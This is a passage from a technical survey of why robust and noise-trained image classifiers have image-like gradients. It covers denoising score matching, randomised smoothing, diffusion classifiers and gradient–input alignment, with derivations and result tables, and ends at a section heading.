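Nearly all the improvement in generation comes from the energy-gap term, before any Langevin samples are used. This supports the idea that energies near the data matter for generation. It also suggests that adversarial cross-entropy alone doesn't arrange them well enough, although the network trained that way collapsed at epoch 41, which may have worsened its FID.

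The energy terms explain much less of the robustness. Adversarial cross-entropy alone gave 62.96%, already well above the 55.52% for the best competing method Jiang and colleagues tested without generated training data. Something else in their set-up must account for most of that lead, and the results need independent confirmation. The paper's introduction also gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the detailed results list that figure under the weaker 20-step attack and give 66.12% for AutoAttack.

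The best version of EB-JDAT had a clean accuracy of 90.39%, an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.30% and an FID of 27.42. The strongest earlier joint model in the comparison had a higher clean accuracy (96.03%) and a better FID (17.38), but its AutoAttack accuracy was only 29.63%. On 100 ImageNet classes at 64-by-64 resolution, another version of EB-JDAT reached 63.02% clean accuracy and 32.40% under AutoAttack. All of these joint models are still far behind dedicated generators at producing images. Wang and colleagues list an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 for a diffusion model from 2020.

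## Gaussian noise and denoising as a route to score-like gradients

Diffusion models generate much better images than joint energy models. They learn the score by learning to remove Gaussian noise, without drawing Langevin samples during training. Noise augmentation and randomised smoothing also expose a classifier to Gaussian noise, so the same mathematics may explain why these classifiers have image-like gradients. This mathematics gives an exact formula for the posterior gradient of a classifier that is optimal on noisy images.

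### From a denoiser to the score

Let x be a clean image and x̃ = x + η a noisy copy, where the noise has variance σ² in every entry. (From here on, E is an average again.) The density of noisy images is

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx

where N(x̃; x, σ²I) is the normal density centred on x. The gradient of that normal density with respect to x̃ is the density itself times (x − x̃)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and dividing by p_σ(x̃) therefore gives

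∇log p_σ(x̃) = (E[x|x̃] − x̃)/σ²

The term E[x|x̃] is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x̃, each weighted by its probability. It is also the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error. Writing D(x̃) for it,

D(x̃) − x̃ = σ²∇log p_σ(x̃)

This is Tweedie's formula. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) credits Robbins with first reporting it, in 1956, and examines its use in correcting the largest of many estimates, which tend to be too high.

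Clean data from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v provide a simple check of the formula. The best denoiser moves a noisy sample x̃ a fraction σ²/(v + σ²) of the way towards the mean. Dividing that displacement by σ² gives (μ − x̃)/(v + σ²), which is the score of a normal distribution with variance v + σ². The formula therefore gives the score of the noisy data, which approaches the clean data's score only as σ shrinks.

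In 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that training a denoiser is a form of score matching. Let s be any function meant to estimate the score. Then

E‖s(x̃) − ∇log p_σ(x̃)‖² = E‖s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖² + constant

The left side contains the unknown score, while the average on the right can be computed from only pairs of clean and noisy images. Expanding both squares shows why the two sides agree. The ‖s‖² terms are identical, and the terms without s are constants. The cross terms match because (x − x̃)/σ², averaged over the clean images that could have produced x̃, is the score at x̃. Lecture notes from the University of Washington set out the algebra line by line.

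If s(x̃) = (r(x̃) − x̃)/σ² for some network r, the average on the right becomes E‖r(x̃) − x‖²/σ⁴, which is the denoising error divided by a constant. Unlike Hyvärinen's objective, this one has no second derivatives. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) proved that an autoencoder's reconstructions also capture the score when training includes a particular kind of regularisation.

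### The gradient of a classifier that is optimal on noisy images

Now suppose a classifier outputs the true class probabilities for noisy images, which is what minimises cross-entropy on them. Let D_i(x̃) = E[x|x̃, i] be the best denoiser for someone who knows the image belongs to class i, and let D(x̃) be the best denoiser for someone who doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the posterior gradient is the score of the class minus the score of all the data. Substituting Tweedie's formula for both scores makes x̃ cancel:

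∇log p_σ(i|x̃) = [D_i(x̃) − D(x̃)]/σ²

So the posterior gradient is the difference between two weighted averages of clean images, divided by the noise variance. This explains the gradient's image-like appearance much more directly than an argument about tangent directions does.

The introduction's three-coordinate example confirms the formula. At the point (2, 1, 0), with noise variance 0.25, the denoisers for the two classes return

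D₊ = (2, 0.8, 0) and D₋ = (1.2, 0.8, 0)

With two classes, the gradient of the log-odds is (D₊ − D₋)/σ² = (0.8, 0, 0)/0.25 = (3.2, 0, 0), and the score of class + is (D₊ − x̃)/σ² = (0, −0.8, 0), both as before. Both denoisers shrink the distractor b from 1 to 0.8, so b cancels in the difference. The off-manifold component c cancels too, because both denoisers return c = 0 wherever the point lies. The posterior gradient is so small because the classifier is nearly certain of class + here, which makes D almost equal to D₊.

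The identity also applies to the two parallel lines for which the tangency theorem failed. The denoisers there differ by 2 in x₂ and nowhere else, so the log-odds gradient is again (0, 2/s²). It is still a difference between two pictures, even though it is orthogonal to the manifold.

The two denoised images depend on the noise level. With very little noise, D_i(x̃) is close to the nearest image in class i, and D(x̃) to the nearest image in any class. At a photograph of a dog, the posterior gradient for "cat" is then roughly the nearest possible cat picture minus the photograph, divided by σ². With a lot of noise, D_i approaches the mean image of the class and D the mean of all images, so the gradient becomes a blurred template. The noise levels used in practice lie between these extremes.

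One limitation is that the identity describes the optimum for noisy data, while adversarial training has a different objective. Another is that a network can output nearly correct probabilities and still have the wrong gradient, though averaging over noise helps with this.

### Averaging a fixed network versus training it on noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a function f with f̂(x) = E[f(x + η)]. To differentiate f̂, write the average as an integral over u = x + η and let the derivative act on the normal density instead of on f:

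∇f̂(x) = E[η f(x + η)]/σ²

The gradient of the smoothed function is the average of the noise vectors, each weighted by the value of f at the noisy input and then divided by the noise variance. It depends only on the values of f, so f need not be differentiable. When f is differentiable, this gradient also equals E[∇f(x + η)], the SmoothGrad average.

If f lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, the formula limits the gradient's length to 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.8 at σ = 0.5. A sharper version of this argument gives the guarantee for which people use randomised smoothing. Let p_A be the averaged probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. The prediction then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

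R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for instance, R is 0.64.

The guarantee holds for any f, even one that has learned nothing about images. Averaging therefore limits the gradient's length without giving it an image-like direction. For example, c is always 0 on the clean data of the three-coordinate example, so a classifier with log-odds 4a + 100c is Bayes-optimal. Its gradient, (4, 0, 100), points almost straight off the manifold. Averaging the log-odds over noise leaves this gradient unchanged because the log-odds are linear. Averaging the probabilities shortens the gradient but keeps its direction. If the classifier is instead trained on data with noise of variance 0.25, dependence on c increases the loss, and the optimal gradient becomes (3.2, 0, 0).

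But averaging does something that training can't do by itself. Let q be the true class probability for noisy images, let f be the network's estimate of it, and let r be the root-mean-square difference between f and q over noisy copies of x. The formula for ∇f̂ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

‖∇f̂(x) − ∇q̂(x)‖ ≤ r/σ

If the network's probabilities are off by 0.05 and σ is 0.5, the error in the smoothed gradient is at most 0.1. The raw gradient has no such bound, because ripples in the output can dominate it. Training on noise makes the values of f accurate, and averaging makes the gradient depend on those values. The target ∇q̂ is an average of the differences D_i − D at noisy copies of x, each weighted by the class probability there. A well-trained, smoothed classifier should therefore have image-like gradients, provided the true gradient is much larger than the error bound.

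### Smoothed networks on ImageNet

Kaur and colleagues ran the main experiment on smoothed classifiers, using a ResNet-50 that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had trained on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise added. They started from a photograph and took 300 gradient steps to raise the target class's logit, averaged over noise with σ = 0.5. They estimated the gradient at each step from 20 noisy copies of the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the result could be up to 40 away from the photograph in Euclidean distance, while robustness guarantees typically cover distances of around 1.

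The altered images took on recognisable features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with an ordinary one. Kaur and colleagues also generated images from blurry seeds, following the method of Santurkar and colleagues. The results resembled the intended class but were often incoherent as a whole. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

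Among networks with σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, high noise tended to produce a single coherent object, while low noise scattered features of the class across the image. Kaur and colleagues don't explain this, but the denoising account suggests a reason. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise to σ/√n, so reducing it to 0.1, a modest difference in brightness, takes about 6 pixels at σ = 0.25 and 100 at σ = 1. At low noise, a classifier can recognise a dog from small patches such as an eye or some fur, and ascent can raise the logit by adding more of them. At high noise, only larger structures remain detectable, so the classifier has to rely on the shape of the whole animal.

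In an appendix they compared training the underlying network with plain noise augmentation and with SmoothAdv, which adversarially trains the smoothed classifier and gives much higher certified accuracy. The images did not differ much in quality, so the extra robustness did not make the gradients more recognisable. They made all these comparisons by eye.

They also varied the number of noisy copies per step from 1 to 75. Using more than 20 made little difference. One copy was enough to produce recognisable features, though the images were slightly less developed (for example, a terrier had fewer ears). Pang and colleagues took the one-copy result as evidence that the alignment comes more from training on noise than from averaging, since an ordinary network's gradients don't show such features.

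The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because if each of the 300 steps uses a fresh noise vector, the ascent as a whole still averages over 300 of them. A better test would run the same smoothed ascent on a network trained without noise. SmoothGrad comes closest to this, since it made an ordinary network's gradients clearer by averaging alone, but only at natural images.

The denoiser identity does not fully cover these experiments. It determines the posterior gradient, but Kaur and colleagues mostly followed the logit gradient, which can include a term shared by all the classes. The path is also long enough that noisy copies of the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, since a move of 40 in one direction is 80 standard deviations of the noise at σ = 0.5. The identity still holds that far out for an optimal classifier, because the noisy density is positive everywhere,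 but a trained network has to extrapolate.

### Why Theorem 5 does not explain the resemblance

Pang and colleagues offer a different explanation for smoothed classifiers, in their Theorem 5. They use σ for the variance of the noise, which is written v here to avoid confusion with the standard deviation above. Let R_G(v) be the average cross-entropy loss on images with noise of variance v. The theorem gives the rate at which the loss changes with the variance, for a fixed network:

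dR_G/dv = ½ E[∇log p_θ(y|x) · ∇log p_v(x|y)]

The first vector is the network's posterior gradient for the correct class, and the second is the score of that class at noise variance v. The average is over noisy images and their labels.

The proof uses the fact that Gaussian noise spreads a density in the way heat spreads through a material, so that ∂p_v/∂v = ½∇²p_v, where ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives. Substituting this into the loss and integrating by parts, with the boundary terms assumed to vanish, moves one derivative onto log p_θ and gives the theorem. For small v,

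R_G(v) ≈ R_G(0) + (v/2) E[∇log p_θ(y|x) · ∇log p(x|y)]

Training on noise therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a term that measures how well the posterior gradient agrees with the class score. Minimising that term pushes the posterior gradient to point opposite to the class score. Pang and colleagues note this, but still count the term as evidence that robust learning has generative properties. The corresponding term in Hyvärinen's objective has the opposite sign, so minimising it increases the agreement.

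One might then expect a classifier trained on noise to have gradients that point away from the typical images of a class. At the Bayes optimum the reverse is true. Write s_y for the score of class y and s̄ for the score of all the data, which is the average of the class scores weighted by p(y|x). The posterior gradient is s_y − s̄, and its weighted average over the classes is zero, so subtracting s̄ from the other factor changes nothing:

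E[(s_y − s̄) · s_y] = E‖s_y − s̄‖²

The inner product is the mean squared difference between the class score and the score of all the data. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the posterior gradient is zero everywhere.

In the three-coordinate example without noise, an image of class + with a = 0.5 lies between the class mean and the decision boundary. The a components of its class score and posterior gradient are 1.5 and 0.48, so both point towards the class mean. At a = 3, the score points back towards the mean and the posterior gradient points away from it, but the gradient is only about 0.00002 because the classifier is nearly certain. The images near the boundary therefore determine the average. To make the average negative, a network would have to become less confident in a class as an image moved towards typical examples of it, which would increase its classification loss.

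The theorem is correct, but its first-order term is better understood as the cost of noise. For the Bayes-optimal classifier, the loss is the uncertainty that remains about the label, and noise can only increase it. If the network's logits are linear, a second integration by parts turns the first-order term into

(v/2) E[ Σ_j p_θ(j|x) ‖∇log p_θ(j|x)‖² ]

This penalizes the length of the posterior gradients, weighting each class by its predicted probability. Reducing the penalty shortens the gradients, which lowers a positive inner product without making it negative. In the example, the gradient of the optimal log-odds falls from 4 with no noise to 3.2 at a noise variance of 0.25 but keeps its direction.

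Pang and colleagues also note that the agreement can't be perfect in either direction, because the gradients of the class probabilities must sum to zero, whereas the gradients of the class densities, weighted by class frequency, sum to the gradient of the overall density. They suggest subtracting a multiple of the clean loss from the noisy loss, which strengthens the first-order term without adding more noise. They also show that a related combination reverses that term's sign.

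Reversing the sign would be a useful test of whether the theorem explains why the gradients resemble images. If it does, the reversed version should make them point along the class score and look at least as good. But the reversed term also rewards a network for having a higher loss on noisy images, which would tend to make it sensitive to noise. Since the first-order term alone pushes in the wrong direction, the explanation for noise-trained classifiers has to come from the optimum of the whole loss, where the denoiser identity applies.

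### From denoisers to certified classifiers

One can also go in the other direction and build a robust classifier out of a model that has learned the score. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, studied diffusion classifiers, which label an image by finding the class that best helps a diffusion model remove noise from it. For an image with d entries and T noise levels, the logit of class y is

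z_y(x) = −(1/dT) Σ_t w_t E‖D_y(x + σ_t ε, σ_t) − x‖²

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, D_y is the diffusion model's denoiser for class y, and the w_t are fixed weights. Without the factor 1/dT, the sum is a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant. These logits are therefore designed to estimate log-densities, unlike an ordinary classifier's. The factor 1/dT flattens the resulting probabilities but doesn't change which class is most probable.

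Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how quickly this classifier's output can change. They expanded the square and, as in the formula for ∇f̂, moved the derivative from the network onto the Gaussian density. Like the smoothing guarantee, the bound relies on averaging over noise and on outputs limited to a fixed range, so it would hold even for a poor denoiser, although whether the prediction is correct depends on the denoiser's quality. The guarantee is rather weak because it assumes that the output changes at the maximum rate all the way along the perturbation. It cannot certify a radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius in practice was 0.156.

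To get larger certified radii, Chen and colleagues combined the classifier with randomised smoothing, which requires it to classify noisy images. Their better method first denoises the noisy image without using a class. It then adds more noise, denoises the result separately for each class, and picks the class whose output is closest to the first denoised image. The method compares class-conditional and unconditional denoisers, much as the posterior gradient does, although at different noise levels.

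They tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with a guarantee at each radius. DensePure, the strongest earlier diffusion-based method, denoises an image and then passes it to an ordinary classifier trained with extra data.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoothed network trained on noise (2019) | 61.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
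| DensePure | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then a diffusion classifier | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| Chen and colleagues' better method | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

These were leading results in 2024, but the version in the table takes about a billion network evaluations to certify one image. On ImageNet at 64-by-64 resolution, Chen and colleagues saved time by first narrowing down the candidate classes. They certified 46.3% of images at radius 0.25, against 37.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

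An accurate model of the score can therefore be used to build a certifiably robust classifier without adversarial training. This doesn't show that a robust classifier must have learned the score, because the guarantees hold for any function averaged over noise. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), for example, a diffusion model removes noise from the image, and a separate, ordinary classifier then labels slightly perturbed copies of the result. The diffusion model has learned what images look like, so the whole system can be robust even if the classifier has learned no density.

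## Distance to the decision boundary and resemblance between gradient and image

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) proposed the last of the five accounts, in which a greater distance from an image to the decision boundary makes the gradient line up with the image.

Start with a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of ⟨x, w⟩, the inner product of the image with a fixed vector of weights w. Its gradient is w everywhere. The shortest route to the boundary runs along w, and a step of length t in that direction changes the output by t‖w‖, so the distance is

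ρ(x) = |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The middle expression is the gradient–input alignment, α(x). For a given image, the only way to make this classifier more robust is to turn its gradient towards the image or its negative.

But a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient can't resemble each of them. In the introduction's three-coordinate example, the log-odds gradient always points along the first coordinate, a, and the alignment is |a|. The alignment is 2 at the point (2, 1, 0) and 0.5 at (0.5, 1, 0), although the gradient is the same at both. Only a nonlinear classifier can have a gradient that changes to match each image.

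### Networks with and without biases

In a network with many classes, the exact distance to the boundary is hard to compute. Etmann and colleagues approximate it by the linearised robustness. If i is the predicted class, this is

ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of [z_i(x) − z_j(x)] / ‖∇z_i(x) − ∇z_j(x)‖

The numerator is the predicted class's lead over class j, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a small step can change that lead. The result is the exact distance if each logit is a linear function plus a constant all the way to the boundary. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, are made of pieces with this form, but the pieces are usually too small to extend from the input to the boundary.

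Now let j be the class that gives the minimum, and write m = z_i − z_j for the lead over it. Etmann and colleagues define the binarized alignment as

α†(x) = |⟨x, ∇m(x)⟩| / ‖∇m(x)‖

Ordinary alignment uses the logit gradient of the predicted class instead.

If a ReLU network has no biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), doubling every pixel value doubles the output of every layer. In general m(ax) = a·m(x) for any positive a. Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives ⟨x, ∇m(x)⟩ = m(x), and therefore

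ρ̃(x) = α†(x)

The linear result thus also holds for a large class of nonlinear networks, at least for the linearised distance. It holds even for a network with random weights, as does the equality of the two off-manifold ratios. If training increases the ratio of the lead to the length of its gradient, alignment must increase by the same amount.

Most networks do have biases. Doubling the pixels and all the biases b together still doubles the output, so the same differentiation gives

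z_i(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓz_i(x)⟩ + ⟨b, ∇_b z_i(x)⟩

The bias term is constant within each linear piece. Let β be the difference between the bias terms of classes i and j, and let u_m and u_i be unit vectors along ∇m and ∇z_i. Then

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β|/‖∇m‖ ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖·‖u_m − u_i‖ + |β|/‖∇m‖

Robustness therefore forces the gradient to align with the image only by the amount that it exceeds the error terms, and the error terms can easily be larger than the robustness itself. An image can be at distance 0.5 from the boundary with a gradient exactly orthogonal to it, if the whole lead comes from the bias. The step from binarized to ordinary alignment can also add a large error, because it multiplies the difference in direction between the two gradients by the norm of the image. For an image with a norm of 28, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10, an angle of only 2° between the gradients adds almost 1 to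 the bound.

Etmann and colleagues also derive a bound that absorbs the bias into the image by moving x along ∇m to a new point and measuring alignment there. The bound is useful only if the new point is close to x and the gradient there has a similar direction.

### Medians and individual images

Etmann and colleagues varied the strength of a gradient-norm penalty to get networks of different robustness. They trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. For each network, they made 1,000 adversarial examples, using three attacks to estimate the distance to the decision boundary.

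On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness under all three attacks. On MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off among the most robust networks.

The results for individual images were different. On MNIST, images with higher linearised robustness also had higher alignment, but on ImageNet the two had no visible correlation in any of the networks. The linearised distance closely tracked the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on both datasets, so the linearisation does not explain the lack of correlation on ImageNet.

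Etmann and colleagues give a statistical reason for the rising medians on ImageNet. The inner product of the image with the normalised gradient had a median of about zero, so it was negative about as often as positive. Median alignment therefore measured only how widely the inner products were spread. This fits poorly with the boundary account, because in a network without biases, the inner product of an image with the predicted class's logit gradient equals that logit, which would normally be positive.

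Robust training could also increase the spread just by making gradients smoother. Most of the variation in a photograph is in broad patches of light and dark, so any smooth gradient will tend to have larger inner products with photographs, of either sign, than static does. Suppose 1,000 coarse patterns capture nearly all of a photograph. A random mixture of those patterns would have a typical cosine of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, with the photograph, which is about 12 times the figure for static at ImageNet size. Smoothing alone could therefore raise median alignment.

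Etmann and colleagues instead attribute the weak pointwise connection on ImageNet to nonlinearity, and suggest that the penalty makes those networks more nearly linear. As evidence, they cite a rise in binarized alignment's share of the first bound, from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. But at a share of 0.85, the bias term is typically less than a fifth of the binarized alignment, so the two-class identity should nearly hold for each image. They also write that their observations hold well for binarized alignment. If those observations include the missing correlation, its absence is hard to reconcile with such a small bias term.

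The MNIST result is easier to explain. The input term ⟨x, ∇m⟩ was about as large as the lead until the median linearised robustness reached roughly 2.4. The term then dropped suddenly to less than half the lead, at about the point where alignment levelled off. Evidently the bias terms now supplied most of the lead. A gradient penalty encourages this, because a constant can increase the lead without increasing the gradient. The network's output probably became nearly flat around each digit, with steeper slopes between these plateaus. An image on a plateau is far from the boundary whether or not its gradient resembles it.

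### How much resemblance the identity requires

Even where the identity holds exactly, it may not require the gradient to look like the image. None of these papers gives the size of the effect, but it is simple to calculate. An image with d pixel values of root-mean-square r has norm r√d. In a network without biases, the cosine between the image and ∇m is ρ̃/(r√d). A random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√d, so the required cosine is ρ̃/r times the chance level, whatever the number of pixel values.

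The table assumes pixel values between 0 and 1, with r = 0.5 for photographs and 0.33 for MNIST, where most pixels are black. For robustness, it uses common attack budgets for photographs and the value at which alignment levelled off for MNIST.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Robustness | Required cosine | Chance level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.4 | 0.26 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
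| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.0026 |

On MNIST the identity may account for some of the visible resemblance. On CIFAR-10 it requires no more alignment with the image than a random gradient would have. On ImageNet it requires six times the alignment expected by chance, but that still puts only about one part in 4,000 of the gradient's squared length along the image. If the rest were random noise, a viewer would have to average over a patch about 37 pixels square, in all three colours, before the image was as strong as the noise. Edges and fur would not be visible at that level, yet the gradients of robust ImageNet networks show both.

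The calculation also suggests that, without biases, an ordinary, fragile network's gradient would have to be more nearly orthogonal to the image than a random vector is. At a robustness of 0.1 on ImageNet, the required cosine is a fifth of the chance level.

A gradient can visibly resemble an image even if the cosine between them is small, because people respond to more than matching pixel values. An outline drawing is easy to recognise, but it may have a cosine near zero with the photograph it was made from. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measured how closely gradients follow edges by correlating the logarithm of the logit gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary vision transformer and +0.56 for both an adversarially trained one and one trained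 with a gradient penalty. The ordinary network's gradients were thus concentrated in flat regions rather than scattered at random. Distance to the boundary doesn't explain why the other two networks' gradients concentrate on edges instead.

### Pixel conventions and the norm of the attack

Alignment also depends on which brightness counts as zero, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel makes mid-grey zero. If the first layer's biases are corrected to compensate, the network's predictions, gradients and distances to the boundary stay the same, but the inner product ⟨x, ∇m⟩ falls by half the sum of the gradient's entries. A network with no biases before the shift generally has them after it, so the exact identity holds only for one choice of zero.

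When black is encoded as zero, a black pixel adds nothing to the inner product between the image and the gradient, however large the gradient is there. On MNIST, a gradient might sensibly highlight the empty gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but this would lower the alignment because it increases the gradient's norm without adding to the inner product.

Etmann and colleagues measured distance in the Euclidean norm and left open whether another norm would give different results. The choice matters for a linear classifier. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the distance to the boundary becomes |⟨x, w⟩|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This distance is largest when w is zero everywhere except at the pixels with the largest absolute values. The most robust gradient for an image would then mark only those few pixels instead of reproducing the whole image.

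Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, develop a theory of this kind of sparsity. When the attack budget limits the change to each pixel, adversarial training implicitly penalises ‖∇f‖₁ instead of the gradient's Euclidean length, which favours gradients with few large entries. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that as the number of training examples and neurons grows, and the attack budget and weight penalty shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a Bayes-optimal classifier that minimises the average ‖∇f‖₁ plus a measure of complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses.

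In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger per-pixel budgets gave sparser gradients, while adversarial training with a Euclidean budget did not increase sparsity. This fits their theory, but sparsity can't be the general reason for perceptual alignment, because networks trained with a Euclidean budget also have recognisable gradients. A penalty on ‖∇f‖₁ also favours a few large entries, whether or not they lie on the object. Such a penalty may not explain all of the sparsity. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compared adversarial training with an explicit penalty on the ‖·‖₁ norm of the loss gradient, and found that adversarial training gave sparser gradients, almost entirely because of the green channel.

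### Why the present image does not predict another class

At best, the boundary account explains why a gradient resembles the image at which it is computed, but not how gradient ascent turns that image into one of another class. The identity constrains only the gradient's component along the image. In a network without biases, moving in that direction only changes the image's contrast, which multiplies all the logits by the same factor and never changes the predicted class.

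For any class t, the same differentiation gives ⟨x, ∇z_t(x)⟩ = z_t(x). If x is a photograph of a cat and t is "dog", this fixes the inner product of the dog gradient with the cat photograph, but it doesn't require the gradient to contain a dog's ears or muzzle. When ascent starts from noise, better alignment with the input would only make the gradient look more like that noise.

Image-like gradients also appear where there is no decision boundary. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 without labels, using an objective that rewards representations for staying informative about an image when it is attacked. The gradients of this objective looked less noisy and more like the images than those of an encoder trained without attacks. Zhu, Zhang and Evans cited Etmann and colleagues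 and treated the resemblance as a sign of robustness. Distance to a decision boundary can't explain the resemblance here, because the encoder assigns no classes.

### Training gradients to align

If alignment itself produces robustness, training a network for alignment should make it robust. Etmann and colleagues suggested the penalty

λ( ‖x‖²‖∇z_i(x)‖² − ⟨x, ∇z_i(x)⟩² )

which is zero when the gradient is parallel to the image. They warned that its first term is also a penalty on the gradient's length, which could produce robustness by itself. At the cosines in the table for photographs, the second term is less than 0.04% of the first, so training would begin with what is almost purely a gradient-norm penalty.

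JARN, an early method, trained a network so that its loss gradient looked like the input image. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists JARN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 50.0% under a 5-step attack, 15.5% under a 20-step attack and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Making the gradient resemble the image had mostly made the network harder to attack in a few steps. The bounds of Etmann and colleagues are consistent with this result because those bounds concern linearised robustness. A network can have a well-behaved gradient at an image even if its output changes sharply a short distance away.

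Sarkar and colleagues, motivated by the same bounds, instead trained a network's gradients to match those of a pretrained teacher. They then restricted the loss gradient to the pixels that mattered most to the teacher, gradually narrowing these to the top 50%. They report 54.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training. Because the target is another network's gradient, this does not test resemblance to the image.

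Ganz and colleagues also trained for alignment without adversarial examples, but they aligned each logit's gradient with images representing that logit's class. The resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones, and more robust when training data were scarce. Adding the alignment objective to adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% against attacks used in training and 5.25% against others. These results are better evidence that image-like gradients can contribute to robustness, but the gradients resemble images of the target class, which isn't part of the boundary account. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that the benefits were small on larger images.

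In that paper, training the logit gradient to match a map of the image's edge strength gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, compared with 56.2% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. When the objective used only the gradient's absolute value at each pixel, the network learned to match the edges but did not become robust. The sign of its gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. So a gradient can follow an image's outlines without making the network more robust, and a display of absolute values would not show the sign changes.

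Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, applied the idea to several layers at once, training the loss gradient at each layer to be parallel to that layer's features. They argue that if the gradient is exactly parallel to the input, a small perturbation orthogonal to the input leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The cosine reached about 0.94 on CIFAR-10 training images but only about 0.5 on test images. At 0.5, the gradient's orthogonal component is still 87% as long as the whole gradient, so the argument hardly applies to new images.

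The robustness of these networks depended heavily on the attack. Under APGD, a strong gradient attack, the network with three aligned layers kept 57.8% accuracy on images that all the compared networks had classified correctly, against 42.5% for adversarial training. Under the targeted version, it kept 19.4%, against 28.0% for adversarial training. This may be because the loss gradient is only one combination of the output gradients. Aligning it doesn't constrain the others, and a targeted attack follows a different combination. Lin and colleagues list accuracies of 86–88% under AutoAttack for every network, including an undefended one that scored zero under the targeted attack. AutoAttack includes a targeted attack of this type, so those figures can't be right if both attacks had the same budget.

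## How alignment with manifolds and scores is measured

Measuring gradient–input alignment requires only an image and the classifier's gradient at that image. Comparing the gradient with the data manifold or the score requires first estimating it, usually with another neural network, so the result depends on that network as well as on the classifier.

### Tangent spaces from a decoder

An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a latent code z of k numbers, and its decoder G turns z back into an image. Each column of the decoder's Jacobian, J = ∂G/∂z, is the direction in which the decoded image changes when one of the k numbers changes slightly. The k columns span the tangent space of the surface of images that the decoder can produce. They are generally not orthogonal, so one takes a singular value decomposition of J and puts the first k left singular vectors into a matrix U. The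 projection onto the tangent space is P = UUᵀ.

The data do not determine the code length k, and Srinivas and colleagues chose 128 for CIFAR-10. A longer code reproduces images better but weakens the test, since every vector lies in the tangent space when k equals the number of pixel values. A shorter code loses fine texture. With 128 numbers for 3,072 pixel values, changing a few strands of fur probably counts as a step off the manifold, even though the result would be a plausible photograph. The tangent space is also estimated at the reconstruction rather than at the photograph itself, which lies some distance from the decoder's surface.

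### Reading sensitivity curves against chance

On the CIFAR-10 sensitivity curves discussed earlier, equal sensitivity on and off the manifold means that about 96% of the squared gradient lies off it, the same as for a random vector. The calculation extends to any other point on those curves. Let r be the off-manifold sensitivity divided by the on-manifold sensitivity. There are 23 orthogonal dimensions for every tangent dimension, so the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold is

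23r² / (23r² + 1)

The last column of the table gives the length of the gradient's tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient, the measure that *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* uses.

| Off-manifold ÷ on-manifold sensitivity | Squared gradient off the manifold (%) | Fraction in tangent space |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 98.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 95.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 85.2 | 0.38 |
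| 0.21 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 0.90 |

When a curve shows that off-manifold sensitivity has fallen to half the on-manifold value, 85% of the squared gradient is still off the manifold, even though the model looks strongly selective. The 85% figure comes from a first-order conversion, so it may be inaccurate at the perturbation sizes that Srinivas and colleagues used.

### Five datasets and their manifolds

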